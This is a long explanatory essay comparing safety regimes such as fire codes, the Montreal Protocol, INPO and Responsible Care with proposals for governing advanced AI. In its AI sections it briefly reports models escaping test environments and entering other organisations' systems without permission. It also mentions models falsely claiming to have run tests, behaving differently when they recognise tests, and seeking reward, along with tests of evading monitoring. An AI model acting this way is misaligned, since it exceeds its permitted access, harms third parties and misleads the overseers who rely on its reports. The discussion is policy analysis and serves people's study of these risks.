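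A building code lets an inspector refuse a permit before anyone moves in, so officials don't have to wait for a fire to learn that a building is dangerous. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) gives some idea of how much this helps. Since 2000, American states and cities have increasingly based their codes on two national models, one for houses and one for larger buildings. New blocks of flats are more likely to have sprinklers, self-closing doors and walls that keep a fire in one part of the building. The table shows fire deaths per million residents in 2023.

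| | Built before 2000 | Built since 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-family houses | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flats | 7.7 | 1.2 |

The death rate is 43% lower in newer houses than in older houses, and 84% lower in newer flats than in older flats. Both kinds of new home have newer wiring and appliances, so the larger drop for flats suggests that the extra protection matters. The residents may also differ, for instance in how many smoke. The figure for new flats comes from only 23 deaths, so the underlying rate could be from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million, but even the top of that range is far below the rate for new houses.

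The rate of fire deaths in the United States fell from 9.13 a year per 100,000 people in 1913 to 1.04 in 2018, according to a curve that Babrauskas (2020) fitted to American records in *Fire Safety*. He lists many likely causes, including central heating in place of stoves and kerosene heaters, building codes, better fire departments, smoke alarms and a decline in smoking, and says that statistics cannot separate their effects. For example, NIST's *Protection From Fire Risks* reports that the share of American homes with a smoke alarm rose from 10% to at least 92% between 1975 and 2000, while fire deaths fell by about half. But smoking also declined in those years, and Schaenman and Sondik, in *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed*, say it was the leading cause of fire deaths.

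The death rate has since risen. The U.S. Fire Administration counted 10.5 deaths per million people in 2015 and 13.1 in 2023. Schaenman and Sondik suspect that fire departments are doing less prevention work, but say that nobody understands the change well. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* reports that American home fires killed 8.9 people per 1,000 reported fires in 2024, compared with 7.1 in 1980. Deaths have still fallen since 1980 because there are fewer reported fires.

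This protection is expensive. Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues (2017), in *Total Cost of Fire in the United States*, put the cost of fire in buildings in 2014 at $328.5 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. Losses made up only $55.4 billion, even counting a money value for each death and injury. The other $273.1 billion was the cost of protection, including $57.4 billion for fire safety in new buildings and $41.9 billion for local fire departments. The protection figure also includes $46.9 billion that nobody paid, the estimated cost of replacing volunteer firefighters with professionals.

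Between 1980 and 2014, yearly spending on fire protection rose by $160 billion in constant dollars, while yearly losses fell by only $50 billion. But there was also much more to burn by the end of that period. The State of Connecticut's *NFPA Reports Total Cost of Fire Up 38 Percent from 1980* summarises an earlier NFPA estimate, which implies that the economy roughly doubled between 1980 and 2010. If losses had doubled too, they would have reached about $210 billion a year, or $155 billion more than they did. On that rough assumption, the extra spending about paid for itself, although people giving up smoking also prevented some of the losses.

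### Grenfell Tower

Codes and tests protect people only if somebody applies them honestly. Early on 14 June 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had added cladding, a layer of panels, to the tower. A public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the cladding did not comply with building regulations and was the main reason the fire spread so fast, according to The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell*. The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, found that all 72 deaths were avoidable.

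The Grenfell inquiry's final report describes failures at every stage. The panels consisted of two thin sheets of aluminium with polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between them. Their maker, Arconic, had tests from the mid-2000s showing that the panels burned much worse when folded into the shape later used at Grenfell. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the danger, though the company has denied selling an unsafe product. A certification body issued a certificate that did not make this difference clear. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, had passed a fire test in 2014 using fire-resistant boards that it did not mention in its marketing, and the inquiry found that staff at the test laboratory were complicit.

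The architects, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each assumed that checking the materials was someone else's job. A fire consultancy wrote that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside of the building and that a later report would confirm this, but it never wrote that report. The council's inspectors approved the work without examining it properly. Central government had known since a test in 2001 how violently such cladding panels could burn, but had not published the result or tightened its guidance.

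This system's many layers of protection shared a weakness, as did the backup generators at Fukushima. People further down the chain relied on documents from companies that wanted to sell the product, so additional approvals did little to make the building safer.

According to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, police finished sending prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations in September 2026, after examining the roles of more than 700 organisations. Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges by June 2027, ten years after the fire. According to The Week, the local council can be prosecuted, but the government department that wrote the guidance cannot.

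Other buildings have the same problem. Loc (2026), in *Nearly half of unsafe cladding buildings await remediation*, reports that owners had finished repairs on only 1,672 of 4,411 buildings with unsafe cladding. Owners, builders and manufacturers have argued over who should pay, while residents have had to live with the danger. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), a bill the government introduced in October 2026 would legally require owners to fix their buildings, with penalties of up to £500,000 for those who ignore an order. It would also let public bodies do the work if an owner refuses, and make it easier to recover the cost from manufacturers. In *Remediation Bill* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the new enforcement powers around the middle of 2027.

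### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

An owner who leaves dangerous cladding in place endangers one building, but a country that releases chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) thins the ozone layer, which shields the whole world from ultraviolet light. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped develop CFCs in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs aren't flammable or poisonous, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and insulating foam.

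In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on and starts again, and can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within a few years, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

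Every country's cuts in CFCs help protect the ozone layer, so each has an incentive to leave the cuts to others. The United States acted anyway, partly because it stood to gain so much. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs by half would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency put the benefits at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country joined in. The figures cover nearly two centuries and depend on contestable assumptions, but the gap is so wide that large errors would not close it. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had long resisted regulation, but in 1986 it backed international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors.

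The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It would take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to fear cutting back almost alone. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade measures overcame the temptation to stay out and let others make the cuts. Each new member closed another market to outsiders, so once enough countries had joined, the rest would lose more by staying out than by joining.

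Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and could not easily afford substitutes for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay the additional cost of switching. The fund began at $160 million and would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and its members had replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out.

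Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and a committee deals with those who miss their targets. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports and tied financial help to its progress, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Smuggling was harder to deal with, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, where a tax had made legal supplies expensive.

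### Finding an illegal gas in the air

A country can report that it has stopped making a gas while some of its factories go on making it. Measurements of the atmosphere provide an independent check. By the 2010s the atmosphere held roughly five million tonnes of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. Sunlight destroys about 2% of this each year, or around 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must have made up the difference. Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators leak, but these leaks should decline slowly as the stock runs down.

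In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half since 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The gas's concentration in the northern hemisphere was also rising relative to that in the southern hemisphere, which suggested a northern source.

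The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers and found 18 that admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, using wind models and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Chinese officials inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase.

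The treaty's members never imposed trade sanctions on China. Exposure seems to have been enough, perhaps because the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting small foam makers who were breaking its own laws. The monitoring was also incomplete. The two stations could account for only about half of the increase, and nobody could locate the rest because large parts of the world are too far from any station. The gas had been leaking for about six years before anyone published the evidence.

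The ozone layer is recovering. According to a scientific assessment organised by the United Nations in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty. Recovery is slow because CFCs already in the air last for many decades. The hole over Antarctica in 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, although its size in any one year depends a lot on the weather. In a study that year, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues accounted for this variation and concluded with 95% confidence that falling levels of CFCs and similar gases explain the recovery.

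A team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated in 2009 what would have happened without the treaty. In their simulation, production of ozone-depleting gases grew by 3% a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Some governments would surely have acted before then, so the estimate overstates the treaty's effect. HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so members agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

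### Reactor owners as hostages

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the owners of other American reactors realised that a meltdown at one badly run plant might lead the public to demand the closure of every plant, even the well-run ones. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

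The owners also had a direct financial stake in each other's safety. American law requires all of them to help pay if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. After Three Mile Island, they set up a mutual insurer for damage to their own plants. It requires members to belong to INPO and charges less for plants that INPO rates highly. Allen's mill owners had reached a similar arrangement in 1835.

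About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 15 to 20 people, some from its own staff and some from rival companies' reactors, to a plant for two weeks. They watch the operators at work, inspect the equipment and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting. Rees found that this put strong pressure on executives with bad plants, because they had to sit among colleagues whose companies those plants endangered.

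Embarrassment did not always lead companies to improve. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the board of the plant's operating company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, since companies listened to their peers partly because a regulator could shut down their plants.

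Meltdowns are too rare to show whether INPO worked, but smaller problems happen often enough to measure. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By 1990 it had about one, and by the end of the 1990s most reactors had none. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, which would be difficult if they often broke down.

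These figures cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every owner joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC imposed many new rules in the same years. Deregulation and the consolidation of ownership also gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that reactors produced about 10% more electricity after these changes.

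INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the cooling water. The damage had grown for years without either INPO or the NRC noticing. The owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO, an international body that uses INPO's methods, but peer review did not lead the company to move the plant's generators to higher ground.

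### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant was majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide. The public lost trust in chemical companies in general, and in 1988 their American trade association made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes for preventing pollution, planning for emergencies and other matters. In the early years they reported on their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

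In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, with other American chemical companies. They used the toxic releases that factories must report to the government, adjusted for factory size, industry and the toxicity of each chemical. Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, such a programme attracts companies that want a good reputation without the effort of improving.

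Two studies from 2013 by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicate this, finding that the programme increased members' pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants but reduced their accidents by about 69%. These results could both be right. An explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, so managers have good reason to take advice on preventing one. Routine pollution harms the neighbours instead, and the members' promise, which carried no penalty if broken, did not reduce it.

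The evidence for Responsible Care is in one way better than that for INPO, because some chemical companies did not join and could be compared with those that did. But the two programmes differed in more than their penalties. INPO oversaw only a few dozen companies, all running similar equipment under one strict regulator. Chemical companies make thousands of different products, and the public is less likely to blame a paint manufacturer for an accident at a pesticide plant than to blame one nuclear operator for an accident at another's reactor.

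### A century of leaded petrol

Midgley, who later helped to develop CFCs, discovered in 1921 that a compound of lead stops petrol engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a plant in New Jersey. Sales stopped while a government committee looked into the danger. The committee had only a few months and mainly examined garage workers and drivers. It found no good reason for a ban, although it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and called for more research. For the next 40 years the lead and car industries paid for most of that research, and their leading expert held that critics had to prove harm.

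In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. He had come across the problem while measuring the age of the Earth, because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. The United States began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78%. This was a major public health success, because lead damages children's brains even at low levels, but it came half a century after the first warnings.

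Other countries took longer. When the United Nations began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, 117 countries still used it. Innospec, one of the last manufacturers of the additive, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

Leaded petrol proved no easier to deal with than CFCs, even though it required no treaty. Most of the lead settles near the road, so a country that bans it gets most of the benefit whatever its neighbours do. But nobody could see a child losing a few points of intelligence, and for decades the people best placed to measure the harm worked for the companies that caused it. Independent scientists could measure the damage from CFCs, and newspapers could print pictures of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

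### Successes chosen with hindsight

In the cases that went well, someone else could check what a company or country was doing, and there were penalties for doing badly. Fire inspectors could refuse a permit, members of the ozone treaty could refuse to trade, and INPO could go to a company's board or rely on the NRC. At Grenfell the inspections were a formality. The members of Responsible Care checked themselves, and the makers of leaded petrol largely did the same for decades.

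But each success had advantages that a new hazard may lack. Fires are frequent and usually small, so towns could learn from thousands of them without losing everything. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several of them could expect to profit from the substitutes. Reactor owners were mostly local monopolies that did not compete for customers and could usually pass the cost of safety on to them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the offshore oil industry create a safety body modelled on INPO, but warned that oil companies compete much more fiercely and are reluctant to share what they know. The commission also wanted the new body kept apart from the industry's lobbying group, but the industry set up a safety centre inside that group.

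A critic can also object that people discuss the Montreal Protocol and INPO because they succeeded. The Berkeley studies of aircraft carriers had the same weakness. It would be better to list the attempts before looking at their results. Steven Hoffman and colleagues did something like this in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), which combined 224 studies of treaties and found that, outside trade and finance, treaties had mostly achieved little of what they were meant to do.

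Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement seemed to make a treaty more likely to work. This finding supports the lesson people usually draw from the Montreal Protocol, and it comes from a much wider set of cases. But governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to a failing treaty would help less than the comparison suggests.

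## Whether an AI system can be safe on its own

AI developers do much of their safety work on the models themselves. They train a model to do what its users intend, to refuse dangerous requests and not to act against the people it works for. Researchers call this technical alignment. Nielsen thinks it cannot make powerful AI safe, however well it succeeds, because safety also depends on things outside the model, just as protecting a city from fire takes more than better matches.

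### The argument from matches

Nielsen's premise is that a deep understanding of nature can be used for harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI system that greatly speeds up science would therefore also uncover new dangers faster, including some nobody suspects today.

Safeguards on one model also don't bind other developers. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) calls this the stability problem. A few years after an enormous team builds a leading AI system, a tiny team can often build a better one. Some of these tiny teams, and some armed forces and companies, will not want safeguards. People can also remove the safeguards from a model once its developer has published it in full.

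The remaining premise is that the danger depends partly on the world outside the AI system. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to one that is already immune. Nielsen points out that even a perfectly obedient AI system could do enormous damage if it obeyed a doomsday cult. People live safely with matches because of fire codes, alarms and fire crews, and Nielsen concludes that powerful AI will require comparable changes outside the AI systems. Companies have little reason to pay for those changes. They do pay for alignment, because customers want well-behaved products, but alignment also speeds up the spread of AI and may bring the dangers sooner.

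These premises support the conclusion that technical alignment is not enough, but not Nielsen's stronger claim that a powerful and stably aligned AI system is an "oxymoron". The premises make it unlikely that *every* powerful system would be aligned, but one system could still remain well behaved for decades while others did not.

People have also made matches and lighters safer, with good results. Safety matches light only on a prepared surface, and since 1994 American rules have required cheap lighters to be hard for small children to use, though neither measure stops an arsonist. The comparison with fire suggests that product safeguards can prevent many accidents but do much less against people who intend harm.

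### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer "that can't be used for bad things".

An email that asks a customer to check their account may come from a bank or from a thief, and the model that writes it may have no information about which. Whether the email does harm depends on who sends it, where its link leads and whether a spam filter catches it. Narayanan and Kapoor blamed several common practices on the assumption that a model can be safe or unsafe on its own. Companies invest heavily in attacking their own models before release, and policymakers look for an amount of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous enough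 to regulate.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions work best on the model and others on the product built around it or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule against either kind is unhelpful. This seems right, because context matters much less for some failures than for others. For example, a model that falsely tells its user that it has run a test is a danger to nearly anyone who relies on it.

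The disagreement shrinks further if a safety claim has to state its conditions of use. Engineers can measure how quickly a car's brakes stop it, but that alone does not determine whether the car is safe. Testers can likewise measure how often a model deceives its users or ignores a restriction. To make a claim about harm, they also need to know who will use the model and what it can access, which is why the proposal for guaranteed safe AI includes a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings.

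### Where AI differs from a match

An AI agent can take steps that nobody asked for. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. None of these incidents required a malicious user or a new scientific discovery. Either a stronger test environment or a model less inclined to break out might have prevented them.

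An AI system that controlled power grids or large numbers of robots could also do great harm with existing technology. Preparing the world for new weapons would not remove that danger, so work on the models' own behaviour remains necessary.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. The company combines fixed tests, records of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one study, models prone to second-guessing their tests obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. The tests gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour but were still useful for comparing models, because the models that scored better also tended to do better in real use.

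Another reply to Nielsen is that only a few companies can build the most capable models. Half a dozen companies can agree on a precaution much more easily than everyone who might misuse AI can. Their agreement could gain time even if smaller developers caught up later.

Defenders could use that time, because AI can strengthen defences as well as attacks. It has already made proving software correct much cheaper. Nielsen discusses more speculative ideas, such as wearable devices that would detect a new germ and help the body respond immediately. Buildings could also keep germs out. Laboratory space designed for dangerous germs costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, so protecting many more buildings might be affordable if biological disasters became common.

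Nielsen worries that defences may arrive too late. An AI system might discover a new danger quickly, while a society may need years to change its buildings, laws and habits. This is a serious objection to relying on defences alone, but nobody knows how long the delay would be or how much AI could shorten it.

### What each side predicts

The two sides agree on more than the comparison with matches suggests. Nielsen finds it plausible that an AI system could escape human control and wants researchers to prevent this. The 2024 notes count successful alignment work as a technology worth speeding up. They also defend imperfect bans by comparing them to the lock on a house, which is useful even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also considers it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate defences, and admits having no good explanation for why life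 has grown safer over the past few centuries if technology keeps adding to the danger.

The main disagreement is about where most of the remaining risk lies, and future incidents could help settle it. If the main problem is how the best models behave, serious harm should come mostly from advanced systems that disobey their users, and it should decline as alignment improves. If Nielsen is right, a growing share of the harm should come from obedient systems and systems without safeguards, including some much less capable than the leading models, even as the leading models become better behaved.

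The escapes from test environments fit the first prediction, but they are weak evidence, because a company can watch its own models misbehave but often cannot see what strangers do with a copy of a published model. A public register of incidents would provide better evidence if it recorded whether the AI system in each one had disobeyed anyone, what safeguards it had, and how far it was behind the best models of the time.

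### Proposals for joint limits

By late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were arguing that one developer's caution was not enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

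OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. The pause put it at a disadvantage, and it did not know whether its competitors were taking similar care. Its position was much like that of an airline that pays to screen its bags without knowing whether other airlines screen theirs.

Three other proposals from the same autumn differ mainly in who would enforce them.

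| Proposal | Who must join | What would be measured | What happens to an actor who stays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Companies with the most advanced models | Whether each company's safety controls work | No legal penalty |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | All leading developers | How well models predict text, and whether people can monitor them | Not stated |
| Law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive | Developers subject to the law | Test results from public agencies or licensed testers | Officials or testers could block training or release |
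| Britain's Manchester Compact | National governments | Not yet settled | No penalty among its listed subjects |

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for controls inside each company, a separate internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the accord has no penalties, but it does call for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years.

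Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves similar gaps. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had published a plan that relies on law instead. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

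Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a research group Anthropic invited to examine its internal data, found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This could be evidence of insincerity, or of how little a company will slow down when its rivals don't. Either way, it is a reason to prefer rules that bind every developer.

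### The trouble with measuring intelligence

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed on 22 November. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

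OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of company code kept out of their training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to around 0.76 for the models that began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

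Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data on behalf of Anthropic but objected to using loss to set a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

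| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit based on loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

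Kaplan also warned that companies would find ways to game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek reward instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where lower scores are better, its small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and its large Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. If larger pretrained models are better behaved, the limit would restrict the safer way of making AI more capable. But Kaplan acknowledged that these scores are harder to interpret when models are better at recognizing tests.

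Comparing companies is also difficult because, as David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, so the second looks much closer to a limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but it would not help outsiders check OpenAI's figures, which come from private code.

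These objections rule out a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research, place outside auditors inside companies, and delay the use of new models to build their successors. The two scientists therefore disagree more about how much to rely on loss than about the aim.

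### Countries and companies that stay out

A limit that only American companies accept might still slow down others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models and copy methods that have proved efficient, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Nielsen is right that one company's safeguards do not bind its rivals, but its pace may partly determine how fast they move. The estimate has not really been tested, because American companies have not slowed down together for long enough to show how others would respond.

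*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

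The compact's membership could be wide enough, but so far the compact has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's list of chemicals, dates for cutting them and restrictions on trade with non-members. It might add similar terms later. Governments signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 that set no limits on CFCs, and agreed on the first cuts two years later.

Governments could use advanced chips for the same purpose as those trade restrictions, by denying them to developers who rejected a common limit. Nielsen points out in his 2024 notes that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. But this threat weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations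 to train, the level above which California's law counts a model as a frontier model.

### Monitoring and the power it gives

Any of these limits would require somebody to monitor developers. Nielsen observes that monitoring has been important in fire safety, aviation and nuclear safety, but that it gives those who do it power over the people they monitor. A government that could see every use of AI could also use that ability against its critics. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and does not think trusting the authorities to behave well is an adequate safeguard.

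Nielsen instead proposes designing monitoring so that inspectors can learn only what safety requires. One example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A company that makes DNA to order could use it to check a customer's encrypted order against a list of dangerous sequences. The check would reveal whether there was a match but nothing else about the customer's research.

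Another example is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for inspectors who need to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspectors send neutrons through the warhead and count how many come out at each point. Suppose 600 would pass through a genuine warhead at one point. The owner secretly starts the detector there at 400, so that it ends at 1,000, and chooses the starting count of every other detector so that it also ends at 1,000. If the warhead is genuine, all the detectors show about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about what is inside.

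An owner could cheat by setting the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which set to use on the warhead being checked and which to use on a warhead they already know is genuine. An owner who prepares one false set has a 50% chance of being caught each time.

Similar methods might let a developer prove a model's test score without handing over the model. They would not reveal a second model the developer kept secret, just as inspecting declared factories would not have found China's illegal CFC producers. Encryption also does not settle who decides what inspectors look for. Officials could add politically unwelcome material to a secret list, and people would struggle to notice. Nielsen accepts that nobody yet knows how to build monitoring that fully protects both safety and freedom.

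Even when a developer gives outside inspectors access, secrecy can make their findings harder for others to check. METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, but Anthropic removed many details from the published report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

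The number of people who need watching depends on how far dangerous abilities have spread. While only a few companies can build the most capable models, inspectors can concentrate on those companies and their data centres. If small groups could build equally dangerous systems on ordinary computers, monitoring might have to extend to homes and private laboratories, where abuse would be much harder to prevent. People who fear mass surveillance therefore have a reason to support narrow inspections of the largest developers now, as long as the law limits what inspectors may collect and how they may use it.
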